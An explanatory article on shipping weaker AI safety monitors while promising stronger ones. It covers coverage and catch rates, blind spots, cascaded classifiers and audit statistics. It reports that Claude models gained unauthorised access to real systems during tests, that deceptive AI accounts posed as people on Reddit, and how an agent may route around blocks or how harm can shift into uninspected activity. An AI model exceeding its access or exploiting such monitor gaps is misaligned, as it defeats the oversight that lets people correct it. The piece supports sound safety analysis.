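# Interim safety measures in AI deployment: shipping a weaker safeguard and promising a stronger one

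## What an interim safety measure is

An interim safety measure in AI deployment is a safeguard that a developer knowingly releases in a weaker form than planned, while promising a stronger version later. Such measures matter most for AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using software instead of only answering questions.

In a hypothetical example, a software company lets its engineers hand programming work to an AI agent. A second AI system, the monitor, checks what the agent does and raises an alarm when something looks harmful. The current monitor judges one action at a time and covers only sessions started from the company's main coding tool, which is where most sessions start. The team wants a monitor that follows every session from beginning to end, wherever it starts, but that will take until the end of March. The company doesn't want to wait, so it switches the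 agent on in January with the current monitor. It writes down what the monitor doesn't cover, keeps the agent away from the servers that customers depend on, ends every session after two hours, and commits to having the stronger monitor ready by the end of March.

The company is invented, but its monitor has a weakness found in real safety controls. OpenAI wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that many safety controls work on individual actions, and that a series of steps can produce an outcome nobody would have approved even when each step looks acceptable.

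### How monitors, classifiers and human reviewers work

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several ways to oversee an AI system: audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. The imagined company's monitor is an example of the second.

Developers often build a monitor by giving a language model the record of an agent's activity and asking whether anything in it looks harmful. The record may include the agent's commands, messages and chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes such monitors as fairly simple to set up. But cost and delay grow with the amount of activity to inspect, and a smaller, cheaper model may judge less accurately. These tradeoffs probably explain much of why developers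 start with a partial version.

Developers can save money by monitoring only a sample of a model's activity. In an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a monitor that sampled a quarter of the tool-using steps from its staff's most common agent setups and a far smaller share of other internal traffic. Because most sessions have many steps, the company estimated that this still covered most prompts from those setups. The monitor excluded most evaluations, as well as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which was monitored separately.

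Two measures describe how good a monitor is. Coverage is the share of all activity it inspects, and the catch rate is the share of harmful activity it flags out of the harmful activity it inspects. A blind spot is a class of activity or harm the monitor can't detect at all. The imagined company's monitor has decent coverage, but its catch rate is likely to be poor for any harm an agent spreads over several innocent-looking steps.

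A misuse classifier scores how likely a piece of text, usually a user's request or the model's answer, is to fall in a forbidden category, such as help with writing malware. If the score is above a set threshold, the software blocks the answer. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more harmless requests, so whoever sets it has to trade one against the other. Some classifiers can check an answer while the model is still producing it.

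Human reviewers take the cases that software can't settle. The Forum thinks people may be better at judging ambiguous cases, but they are slow and always too few, so they mostly read what an automated stage has escalated. At Anthropic in April, researchers read roughly 50 trajectories (records of single agent runs) a week. "Human oversight" can therefore involve very little watching. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that the developers it studied rarely watched their software agents work and relied on checking the output. The researchers suspected that this was because the developers assigned small, quick tasks. Relying on such checks would be worse with an agent that works for two hours.

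Safeguards also differ in whether they act before or after the harm. A blocking safeguard holds back an action until it passes a check. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one for OpenAI's coding agent. The agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and a separate agent approves or denies any action that would reach outside the sandbox. Previously, users had to approve such actions themselves or give the agent full access.

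Review afterwards lets the agent keep working while a person or a program goes through the logs. It is cheaper and interrupts nobody, but it can't prevent the first harm. Anthropic relied on it in April for actions whose consequences staff could reverse, or whose impact was small compared with the value of catching the model misbehaving. A check that runs alongside the agent without pausing it has a similar weakness. *Cadence* (2026), a paper on guiding coding agents, warns that a severe error can become impossible to recover from before the inspection finishes. If the imagined company's monitor raised its alarm an hour late, the delay would be a nuisance if the agent had deleted a test file but a disaster if it had deleted a customer database, which is why the agent is kept off the customer servers.

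### The four parts

The imagined company ran a working but weaker safeguard, wrote a list of its gaps, imposed restrictions to offset them, and made an upgrade plan. An interim measure in the full sense needs all four.

Without the interim safeguard, the company would have only a promise of a stronger one. The agent would run unwatched from January to March, and the company would learn much less about how it behaves during those months.

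The engineers who built the monitor already know its gaps, so the written list is probably the easiest part to skip, but other people need it. A manager who hears of no alarms for six weeks will take that as good news, unaware that some sessions could never have set one off. The list also defines what the upgrade has to achieve. If nobody recorded in January that the monitor judges each action on its own, people could mistake a March release that only extends the same monitor to more sessions for the full measure.

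Publishing a list of a monitor's known weaknesses is awkward. Anthropic omitted these details about its own monitoring from the public version of its April update to keep them out of search results and later models' training data. A secret list can still be useful, as long as someone outside the team that built the monitor reads it.

Compensating restrictions reduce the danger while the upgrade is pending. The options the Forum describes include sandboxes with limited network access, human approval before code runs, and time limits on autonomous work. A restriction does the most good when it addresses a particular gap in the safeguard. The two-hour limit does this, because a monitor that judges single actions is weakest on long sequences. A rule that only senior engineers may start a session would not address that weakness. Without restrictions, the agent is allowed to do as much under the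 weak monitor as it would be under the strong one, and the company is in effect betting that the difference won't matter before March.

The US government has a standard form for an upgrade plan, called a *plan of action and milestones*. NIST, the American standards institute, defines it as a document that sets out the tasks, the resources they need, the milestones and the scheduled completion dates. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, uses such plans for weaknesses in its own computer systems, and its version covers the staff, technology and funding for each fix. The funding deserves as much attention as the date, because an upgrade due in March probably won't be ready if nobody is working on it. If there is no upgrade plan, the weaker safeguard is not an interim measure.

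### Practices that resemble it

Staged release often accompanies an interim measure, and people confuse the two. In a staged release, a developer starts with a small group of users, watches closely, and widens access as it gains confidence in its controls. The number of users grows, but the safeguard may stay the same throughout. A small first group can serve as a compensating restriction, but if access widens on schedule while the safeguard stays the same, that restriction is lost while the safeguard is still weaker than the one promised.

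An interim measure involves a knowing choice, which the developer can be asked to justify, so patching a flaw that nobody knew about doesn't count as one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported in August 2026 that the filters had been off for the contractor chats for eleven months. Unless somebody at Anthropic knew this at the time and had recorded it, the episode was a failure rather than an interim measure.

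Unlike an interim measure, a precautionary safeguard is stronger than the evidence strictly demands. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), if the company could not show that a model fell far enough below a dangerous level of capability, it would act as though the model had passed that level and apply the stronger protections. Such a safeguard may also be temporary, but later evidence might justify relaxing it rather than strengthening it.

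A permanently lower standard differs from an interim measure because no stronger safeguard is due to replace it. For example, Anthropic lets some outside testers use versions of its Claude models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that this lets the testers measure what the models can do and carry out defensive work. Restoring the safeguards would defeat that purpose. Such a standard may be reasonable, and people can argue about it as it stands. Describing it as interim is a problem because the developer can then answer every objection by saying that something better is coming.

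### Weaker than what?

Calling a safeguard "weaker" invites a comparison, and there are three that people commonly have in mind.

Every interim measure, in the sense used here, is weaker than the planned design, but this alone is little evidence of danger. The March monitor, for example, might be better than the company strictly needs.

An interim safeguard may instead be weaker than the developer's own published standard, in which case the developer has broken its word, regardless of the danger. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy covered cases where a model needed the company's "ASL-3" safeguards but the company could not put them in place at once. Two senior officers could then approve "interim measures" if these gave the same level of assurance as the full standard and differed only in being faster or simpler to implement. Examples included blocking the model's responses, switching to a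 less capable model for certain subjects, and making automated monitoring more sensitive. If no such measure was adequate, Anthropic said it would withdraw the model.

Under that policy, an interim measure was cruder than the full one but no less safe, and customers got refusals and poorer answers as a result. This is a much stricter standard than "interim" usually implies. The imagined company's monitor would meet it only if the restrictions made up for the entire difference in safety.

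Published standards can also change. Under the same policy, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if a rival developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk itself. A safeguard that fell short of the old standard could then meet the new one without any improvement. Anthropic has since replaced that version of the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026.

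Lastly, a safeguard may be weaker than the risk requires. The Forum describes developers applying their safeguards and then asking whether the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains, is acceptable for going ahead. A safeguard that leaves too much residual risk is unsafe by definition, whereas one that falls short of a plan or a published standard may still be safe. This comparison is also the hardest of the three to make. Anyone with the documents can check a monitor against a plan or a published standard. To check it against the risk, someone has to estimate how often the agent would do harm, how much of that harm the monitor would miss and how bad the results would be, and then decide how much is tolerable. Competent people can disagree about the same monitor. A safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, at least lets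 others examine and challenge the estimate.

### Two borderline cases

The first is a safeguard whose gaps are discovered only after launch. During limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods, OpenAI saw failures that its earlier tests had not captured. It paused access, built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can halt a session, and then restored limited access. The original controls were not an interim measure before the discovery, because OpenAI had no list of gaps and no upgrade plan. It had kept access limited because it expected its tests to miss something, but it had not identified a specific gap for an upgrade to close. The controls did not become an interim measure after the discovery either, because OpenAI paused access. If it had left the model running while it built the new monitor, they would have become one immediately, whether or not anyone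 used the term.

Anthropic's case is harder to classify. In July 2026 the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in an outside partner's environment. It later acknowledged that it had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic had already reported in its April update that its main internal monitoring left out most evaluations. It had therefore documented part of the gap months earlier, without imposing restrictions strong enough to match it. A documented gap still counts as known even if it was underestimated, so from April onward this arrangement looks more like an interim measure with a missing part than an undiscovered flaw.

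The second borderline case is a plan with no date. A plan can use a trigger instead, meaning a condition, such as a measured capability, that obliges the developer to upgrade, restrict or stop. It also matters whether the activity continues in the meantime. When Anthropic wrote in August that some high-risk training environments would need an updated classifier, which it planned to deploy "soon", the vagueness added little risk as long as those environments stayed paused. With a system in daily use, an equally vague plan would let risk build up until the upgrade was finished.

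A reasonable test is whether anyone can name a day or an event after which the promise would be broken. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* includes one goal that passes, which is to have intensive monitoring of the company's internal AI development by January 1, 2027. Another project on the same page fails. In May 2026 the company said it was undertaking a major effort to improve, for safety reasons, how it retains data for certain future models, but it declined to set a public date because it said its internal processes would supply enough pressure. They may well do so, and staff may have an internal deadline, but nobody outside the company could tell when the work was late.

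## What a simplified monitor misses, and how the risk adds up

A late upgrade matters because harm gets past the weaker monitor in the meantime. Simple arithmetic is enough to estimate that harm, but the estimate can mislead anyone who doesn't know what kinds of harm the monitor misses.

### Kinds of blind spot

The simplest blind spot is activity that nobody inspects. This may be an oversight, but often it is deliberate, to save effort. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks risky actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads and searches skip the classifier because they change nothing. Edits inside the user's project skip it too, since the user can review them through version control. Both exemptions are sensible and make routine coding faster, but a harmful edit inside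 the project would raise no alarm, however good the classifier was.

Some harm is visible only across a long sequence of actions, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. Even a monitor that reads everything can fail on long inputs. Google DeepMind uses probes to look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. Training on long inputs would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results, so the team redesigned the probe.

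A correct alert can also come too late, for example after an agent has deleted a customer database. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, notes that OpenAI sometimes runs one of its slower safeguards asynchronously, so users don't wait for the verdict.

A monitor can also miss harms it wasn't built to detect. The classifiers in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they can't be expected to stop an agent from deleting a database. Developers know about that limit, but they can't list every harm in advance. Researchers at OpenAI write that "unknown unknowns" inevitably appear once models are exposed to the full range of real use.

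An average catch rate can hide kinds of harm that a monitor never catches. Suppose ten kinds of harm are equally common. A monitor that catches each kind 70% of the time has the same average catch rate as one that always catches seven kinds and never catches the other three. But with the second monitor, those three kinds could recur for months without raising an alarm.

Lastly, both attackers and agents can adapt to the monitor. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers typically develop new methods once a defence works, and Kramár and colleagues say their own improvements did little against attackers who adapt. An agent can also get past the monitor without any malice, because after a block it may look for another way to finish the task. Auto mode tells the agent to find a safer route, and it hands control back to the user after three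 blocks in a row or twenty in a session. That limit matters because repeated attempts increase the risk. If each attempt at a harmful action had an independent 11% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three would succeed is about 30%.

### Counting the misses

A short formula gives the number of harmful sessions that a monitor can be expected to miss:

expected misses = sessions × rate of harm × (1 − coverage × catch rate)

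The share of all harmful sessions that the monitor flags is its coverage times its catch rate, and the share it misses is one minus that product.

A developer much larger than the imagined company might run 1,000,000 agent sessions a month. If 1 in 100,000 is harmful, that is 10 harmful sessions a month. The interim monitor, with 80% coverage and a 70% catch rate, flags 56% of them and misses 4.4. The full monitor, with 98% coverage and a 90% catch rate, flags about 88% and misses about 1.2. The interim monitor therefore misses about 3.2 more harmful sessions a month than the full one.

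By the same formula, improving only the monitor's coverage or only its catch rate would close half the gap or less. If the developer extends the interim monitor to 98% of sessions without improving its catch rate, it still misses 3.1 harmful sessions a month. If the developer raises the catch rate to 90% but leaves coverage at 80%, it misses 2.8.

This is a good reason to check the two numbers separately. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its claims about monitoring one at a time. One claim is that monitors run everywhere the developer uses its models internally. Another is that the monitors would detect a rogue deployment.

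To measure how much harm the monitor prevents, a developer should count only the alerts that arrive in time to stop it. If one in five of the interim monitor's alerts came too late, it would stop only 45% of harmful sessions, and 5.5 a month would continue. The formula also treats every miss as equally bad, so a developer facing one possible catastrophe and many small mishaps should calculate the risk of each separately.

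Harmful sessions are so rare that a more sensitive monitor would mostly raise false alarms. In its tests of auto mode, Anthropic measured false alarms on 0.4% of harmless actions. If the interim monitor wrongly flagged the same share of harmless *sessions*, it would produce about 3,200 false alarms a month and fewer than six real ones. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would produce about 40,000 false alarms a month. Someone has to review every alarm, and reviewers who spend months dismissing false ones may well dismiss a real one.

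### What a delay costs

If use stays steady, the simplified monitor produces 3.2 extra misses a month, which adds up to about 19 over a six-month wait for the full monitor and about 39 over a twelve-month wait.

Use of AI agents is rarely steady, however. Suppose the number of sessions doubles every three months, staying level within each quarter. The gap now produces about 10 extra misses in the first quarter, then 19, 39 and 77. The total is about 29 after six months and 145 after twelve, so doubling the delay multiplies the harm by five. (If use grew smoothly instead of in steps, the totals would be higher, at about 42 and 209, but the ratio would still be five.)

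If use doubles at regular intervals, doubling a delay multiplies the extra misses by 1 + 2^(original delay ÷ doubling time). When use doubles every three months, doubling a six-month delay multiplies them by five, and doubling a nine-month delay multiplies them by nine.

More than half of the 145 misses fall in the last three months, so an extension late in the year adds far more misses than one of the same length in spring. This is also a reason to limit use while the upgrade is pending. If the developer held sessions at their January level, the twelve-month total would be 39 again, even if the upgrade were just as late.

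The totals depend on the assumed rate of harm, which is the number a developer is least likely to know. If 1 session in 10,000 were harmful, every total would be ten times larger. The factor of five doesn't depend on that rate, so a developer can be fairly confident that delay is becoming more harmful without knowing how harmful it was at first.

The safeguard itself may cause some of the growth. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, or proposed code changes, and that agents can run for longer without interruption. Heavier users may be more likely to switch it on. Still, replacing human approval with a monitor removes a limit on use, and an estimate based on last month's sessions won't account for that.

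### When harm moves into uninspected activity

Multiplying coverage by catch rate assumes that harm is as common in uninspected sessions as in inspected ones. In the worked example, the monitor inspects 8 of the 10 harmful sessions each month.

Suppose that half of those 8 harmful sessions move into uninspected activity. The monitor then inspects only 4 harmful sessions and catches 70% of them, so detection drops from 56% to 28% and monthly misses rise from 4.4 to 7.2. Coverage is still 80% of sessions, and the developer's dashboard might show no change except fewer alarms. If half the harmful sessions within the full monitor's coverage also moved out, it would miss 5.6 a month, more than the 4.4 the interim monitor missed before the shift.

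A determined attacker might cause such a shift, but so might ordinary impatience, because the most impatient users are probably not running the safest sessions. Before auto mode became the default, Claude Code prompted users to approve actions one by one, and many found ways to avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. As of June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

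The assumption can also be wrong in the developer's favour. If a team points its monitor at the riskiest work, covering 50% of sessions might catch 90% of the harm. Auto mode tries to do this by exempting harmless-looking actions, but in at least one test it didn't succeed. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test in which 160 of 253 agent actions (63%) reached the classifier. The published error rates imply that 91 of the 142 harmful actions (64%) reached it, so harmful actions skipped inspection about as often as harmless ones.

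### How well real monitors perform

The rates in the worked example are invented. Published measurements vary widely, and developers measure different things, so the figures below do not form a ranking. Most of the safeguards are in live use. The exception is a test of "AI auditors", language models that read an agent's transcript afterwards, from Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*

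| Safeguard | Design | Harm caught | False alarms | Added cost | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, first version | One classifier for requests, one for answers | 95% of the jailbreaks that worked on an unguarded model | 0.38 points more refusals | 23.7% more compute | Anthropic |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Probe on all traffic, then probe and classifier together | All but one high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of harmless queries | About 1% more compute | Anthropic |
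| Auto mode, company test | Fast filter, then slower reasoning on what it flags | 83% of 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes; 94% of 1,000 artificial data leaks | 0.4% of actions | Some extra text processing per action | Anthropic |
| Auto mode, outside stress test | As above | 19% of 142 harmful actions | 19.8% of harmless actions | Not given | BestHub |
| Gemini misuse detection | Probe, with a language model for uncertain cases | Fewer errors than the language model alone | Included in the error score | About 1/50 of the language model's cost | Kramár and colleagues |
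| AI auditors | Language model reads the transcript afterwards | Nearly all cheating on tasks; about 80% of deliberate underperformance | 5% | Not given | Hall and Thompson |

The two miss rates measured for auto mode, 17% in the company's test and 81% in the outside test, are far apart. The company used 52 real actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so its test left out any harm that nobody noticed. The sample is also small enough that the result fits a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The outside test used 128 scenarios built from ordinary maintenance jobs, such as cleaning up old files, and varied how specific the request was and how much damage could follow. Another Claude model, with some human checking, decided which actions counted as harmful. Scenarios built to probe a weakness will exaggerate it, so 81% is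 a poor estimate of the miss rate in everyday use. A risk calculation that uses the 17% figure should still allow a wide margin of error.

Most of these designs are cascades, in which a check that needs little compute screens everything and a check that needs more is run only on what seems suspicious. Kramár and colleagues note that using a comparably capable model to check every interaction could double the cost of running the system, whereas a probe reuses numbers the monitored model has already computed. Their cascade uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends the cases in between to a language model. In one version, about 8% of cases went to the language model.

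In a cascade, a later stage can also release harmful actions that an earlier stage caught. Auto mode's fast filter missed 6.6% of the 52 real dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The slower second stage cut those false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%, because it released about one in nine of the dangerous actions the filter had caught. Anthropic reports that, in the misses it examined, the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

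Some safeguards have quickly become cheaper to run. Anthropic deployed the first Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and by January 2026 it had a version that added about 1% to computing costs and refused fewer harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues measured the refusals in a shadow deployment, a trial on real traffic. Monitoring agents is still expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

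The improvement in robustness is harder to establish. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older classifier design (about 0.019 per thousand) and one in 198,000 on the newest (about 0.005 per thousand). But with only one success, the newest system's true rate could be as high as 0.024 per thousand, which is above the older design's measured rate, so the count alone is inconclusive. The new design is probably better, and the testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak (a single method that works on most forbidden questions) also suggests this.

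A monitor's value also depends on the alternative, and people are poor monitors. A research vendor working for Anthropic showed one clearly dangerous command to each of 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 13.6% of them refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts, the refusal rate was about 5%. The programmer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but pointed out that it still lets through the other 11%.

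### Why a quiet record proves little

Outside a test, nobody labels the harmful sessions, and a developer usually has only a log with few or no alarms. The log doesn't prove that the system is safe, though it is easy to read it that way, because the monitor may have missed harmful sessions.

Statisticians judge such a record with a shortcut called the "rule of three". If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate is about 3/*n*. The rule holds because, if each trial has probability *p* of producing the event, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives almost exactly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

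Suppose the imagined company from the previous section runs 2,000 sessions in six weeks without an alarm. Even with a perfect monitor, the rule would only show that fewer than about 1 session in 670 is harmful. If the monitor flags 56% of harmful sessions, the 2,000 sessions count as only 1,120, and the limit rises to about 1 in 370. An agent that did something harmful once in every 1,000 sessions could easily produce this record.

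The rule gives no limit for harm in the monitor's blind spot. The monitor has no chance of flagging such harm, so no session counts as a useful trial, however many the company runs. A record with no flags is therefore evidence only about the kinds of harm the monitor can detect.

The rule also holds only if the trials are independent. Sessions that share a model and tools can all fail for the same reason, and a new model can behave differently from the one that produced the good record. Harmful attempts that adapt to the monitor aren't independent either, since last month's failed attempts may influence this month's.

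The absence of real alarms is more informative in a very large deployment, but still ambiguous. The developer with a million sessions a month should expect between five and six real alarms, and the chance of seeing none is only about 1 in 270. If none came, harm might be rarer or the monitor worse than the developer assumed, and the developer couldn't tell which from the log.

### Ways to find the gaps

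The most direct remedy is a random audit, in which reviewers closely read sessions drawn at random from all activity, including what the monitor never inspects. The rule of three applies if the reviewers can recognise harm when they read it. If an audit of 3,000 sessions finds no harm, then with 95% confidence, at most about 1 in 1,000 sessions is harmful.

Auditing a sample of sessions is useful for finding common problems but nearly useless for rare ones. To show that harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 sessions, reviewers would need to audit 300,000 sessions and find no harm. If they read 50 a week, about as many as Anthropic's researchers were reading in April, a year without finding harm would only show that the rate is below roughly 1 in 870. Auditors can do better by drawing extra sessions from uninspected activity. If a fifth of activity is uninspected, a random sample of 3,000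 sessions contains only about 600 from that fifth.

Language models can read far more than people can, but using them this way is expensive. Hall and Thompson describe an investigation of about 1,300 agent transcripts by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The fees for AI analysis came to roughly $400,000. Hall and Thompson judge AI auditors very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not reliable enough when almost every case must be caught. Even the estimate is difficult for very rare harm, because false alarms vastly outnumber real cases and people still have to separate the two.

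A developer can measure the monitor's catch rate by planting artificial harmful sessions and counting how many it flags. If it flags all of 100, the rule of three puts its miss rate for *sessions like those* below about 3%. The developer should follow each planted session to the end of the process, since a later filter may discard the flag or a reviewer may dismiss it.

Monitors can also improve on the planted cases without improving in general, so testers should hold some cases back. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with one set of synthetic cases, let Anthropic strengthen the classifier, and then tested it on another set that Anthropic did not have. The stronger classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Planted cases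 don't cover harms that no tester thought of, so they work best alongside random audits. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists both, along with adversarial testing, among the company's checks on its internal monitoring.

A second detector can cover what the monitor misses if the two fail independently. Suppose the large developer adds one with the same 70% catch rate but runs it on every session. Where both detectors run, only 9% of harm gets past both. Overall misses fall from 4.4 a month to 1.3, almost as few as with the full monitor.

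Real detectors tend to fail on the same cases. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, auto mode let through 116 dangerous commands. If the testers' failures had been independent of the classifier's, they should have refused about 16 of these, but they refused only 6. AI reviewers can also share a weakness with the agent they review. METR's investigators found that the model helping them often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier partly for this reason.

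Detectors that work from different evidence have a better chance of catching what the others miss. In Anthropic's tests, a probe reading the model's activations and a classifier reading the conversation caught different attacks, and worked better together than either did alone. Members of the Frontier Model Forum test safeguards both individually and in combination, which shows how much their failures overlap. OpenAI's researchers have tried using users' reactions as evidence, since these may show that something went wrong even when the users don't know what. Users react only after the model has acted, so this method is better at revealing a blind spot than at preventing the first harm from it.

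## The argument for deploying now and upgrading later

The imagined company switched its agent on in January with a monitor it knew to be incomplete. It could defend that decision with an argument that has five premises:

1. Waiting for the full measure has real costs.
2. The interim measure lowers risk.
3. The company knows the interim measure's gaps, and they are bounded.
4. The company can contain or reverse any harm that occurs in the meantime.
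5. The full measure will arrive before the risk outgrows the interim one.

Therefore the company is justified in deploying now.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because all five premises could hold for a deployment whose remaining risk is worse than the consequences of waiting. The company also has to compare the two, which is harder when they would fall on different people.

### The cost of waiting

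Driverless cars are the clearest example of the harm waiting can do, because human drivers go on killing people in the meantime. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes research by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, who found that introducing the cars once they are merely better than human drivers, instead of nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

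This is true of few AI agents. If the imagined company waited until the end of March, it would lose three months of faster programming and some money, but probably no one would die. Delay matters more where AI could speed up medical research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that his father died of a disease just a few years before there was a cure. But in the same essay he calls for slower progress in AI capabilities, so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

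Kalra and Groves also assume that the cars are already safer than the drivers they replace. A developer that borrows their argument must show that its own system is likewise safer than what it replaces, which depends on premise 2.

### Learning from real use

Another reason not to wait is that some failures appear only in real use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap, so it treated early systems with great caution and at first withheld its language model GPT-2. The company now expects steady progress, in which developers learn from each system how to make the next one safer, and it concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

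OpenAI's experience gives this view some support. After two years of offering its language models to outside developers, the company reported that misuse often differed from what it had feared most. It also turned incidents from internal use of its long-running model into new tests, and found that improving the model on those tests made it behave more safely in use.

But learning from deployment is a much better reason for a small, closely watched release than for a wide one. OpenAI learned from its long-running model while access was limited and the company could still pause the whole deployment. A wider release adds risk faster than it adds lessons, because developers learn little from seeing the same failure again. They also learn only from the failures they notice, and a weak monitor reveals fewer of them. Anyone who defends a weak monitor as a way of learning therefore has to explain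 how they would find the failures it misses.

### Users and bystanders as test subjects

If developers release a system partly to discover how it fails, the people exposed to it are test subjects, whether or not they know it. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel accepts that description in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015). He argues that introducing a new technology amounts to an experiment on society, because new technologies have effects nobody foresees, however carefully people study them beforehand.

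Medical researchers ask their subjects for informed consent, but van de Poel doubts that this can work for technology. A developer often can't identify everyone who might be harmed. Requiring consent from each of them would give every individual a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else. And when the risks are unknown, no one has the information needed for an informed choice.

Van de Poel proposes 16 conditions in place of individual consent. The experimenter should first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, such as laboratory tests, and then scale up gradually. Subjects should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw. A democratically legitimate body should approve it, and its hazards and benefits should be shared fairly among groups.

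The imagined company can meet some of these conditions for its own engineers, who can read the list of gaps, complain about the agent or refuse to use it. Its customers can't do any of this, and would gain little from faster programming if the agent destroyed their data. Keeping the agent off customers' servers is therefore fair as well as cautious, because it leaves most of the risk with people who know about it. The owners of the computer systems that Claude models entered without authorisation during testing had no such protection.

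People object to unannounced experiments even when the harm is hard to measure. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses comments from a field experiment in which undisclosed AI accounts argued with users of a Reddit forum, some using invented professional or trauma-related identities. The experiment ended after users, moderators and the platform protested about the lack of consent and the breach of the forum's rule against undisclosed automation. Breaking that rule harmed the community as a whole, and no individual member could have agreed to that harm.

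A developer could reply, probably correctly, that almost every new product exposes some people to risks they never accepted, and that few would meet all 16 conditions. But informing people and letting them withdraw are modest demands, and a developer that doesn't disclose its safeguard's gaps makes it hard for outsiders to learn about the risk or withdraw from it. Anthropic may have good reasons for keeping its monitor's weaknesses private, but doing so weakens any claim that outsiders accepted the risk.

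### Lower risk than what?

Whether premise 2 is true depends on what would happen without the deployment. A weak monitor catches more than no monitor, but it may catch less than the safeguard it replaces. Anthropic acknowledged this when discussing auto mode's 17% miss rate. It called auto mode a substantial improvement for users who had switched off all permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for users who carefully approved every action themselves.

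The example of the developer with a million agent sessions a month shows how much the conclusion can change. With the interim monitor, 4.4 harmful sessions get through each month. The figure below for human engineers is invented.

| What would happen otherwise | Harmful incidents a month | Effect of deploying with the interim monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs with no monitor | 10 | 5.6 fewer |
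| Engineers do the same work by hand and cause 6 similar incidents | 6 | 1.6 fewer |
| Nobody does the work until the full monitor is ready | 0 | 4.4 more |

Comparing a weaker safeguard with unmonitored use is fair when the unmonitored use would happen anyway. A developer that could simply leave the agent switched off would be taking credit for preventing harm that only its own decision to deploy could cause. Anthropic had a reasonable claim to the comparison, because a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were already starting with permission checks bypassed.

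Making auto mode the default also affected people who were still getting permission prompts. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of these prompts, so most users probably weren't reviewing them very carefully. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded these sessions, and because they had all been flagged, the percentages aren't rates for ordinary use. They still suggest that comparing auto mode with a careful human reviewer overstates how safe manual approval is for most people.

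The last row of the table can be unrealistic in the other direction. If a company bans the agent, some engineers may use an unapproved one, and others will make their own mistakes. The fairest baseline is what people would do if the developer held back the agent, and the developer should have to give evidence for that baseline.

Baselines can also shift. A developer may judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what is already available, including rivals' models. Absolute risk can then keep rising, because each release seems to add little risk compared with the one before, and nobody approves the total.

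### Are the gaps known and bounded?

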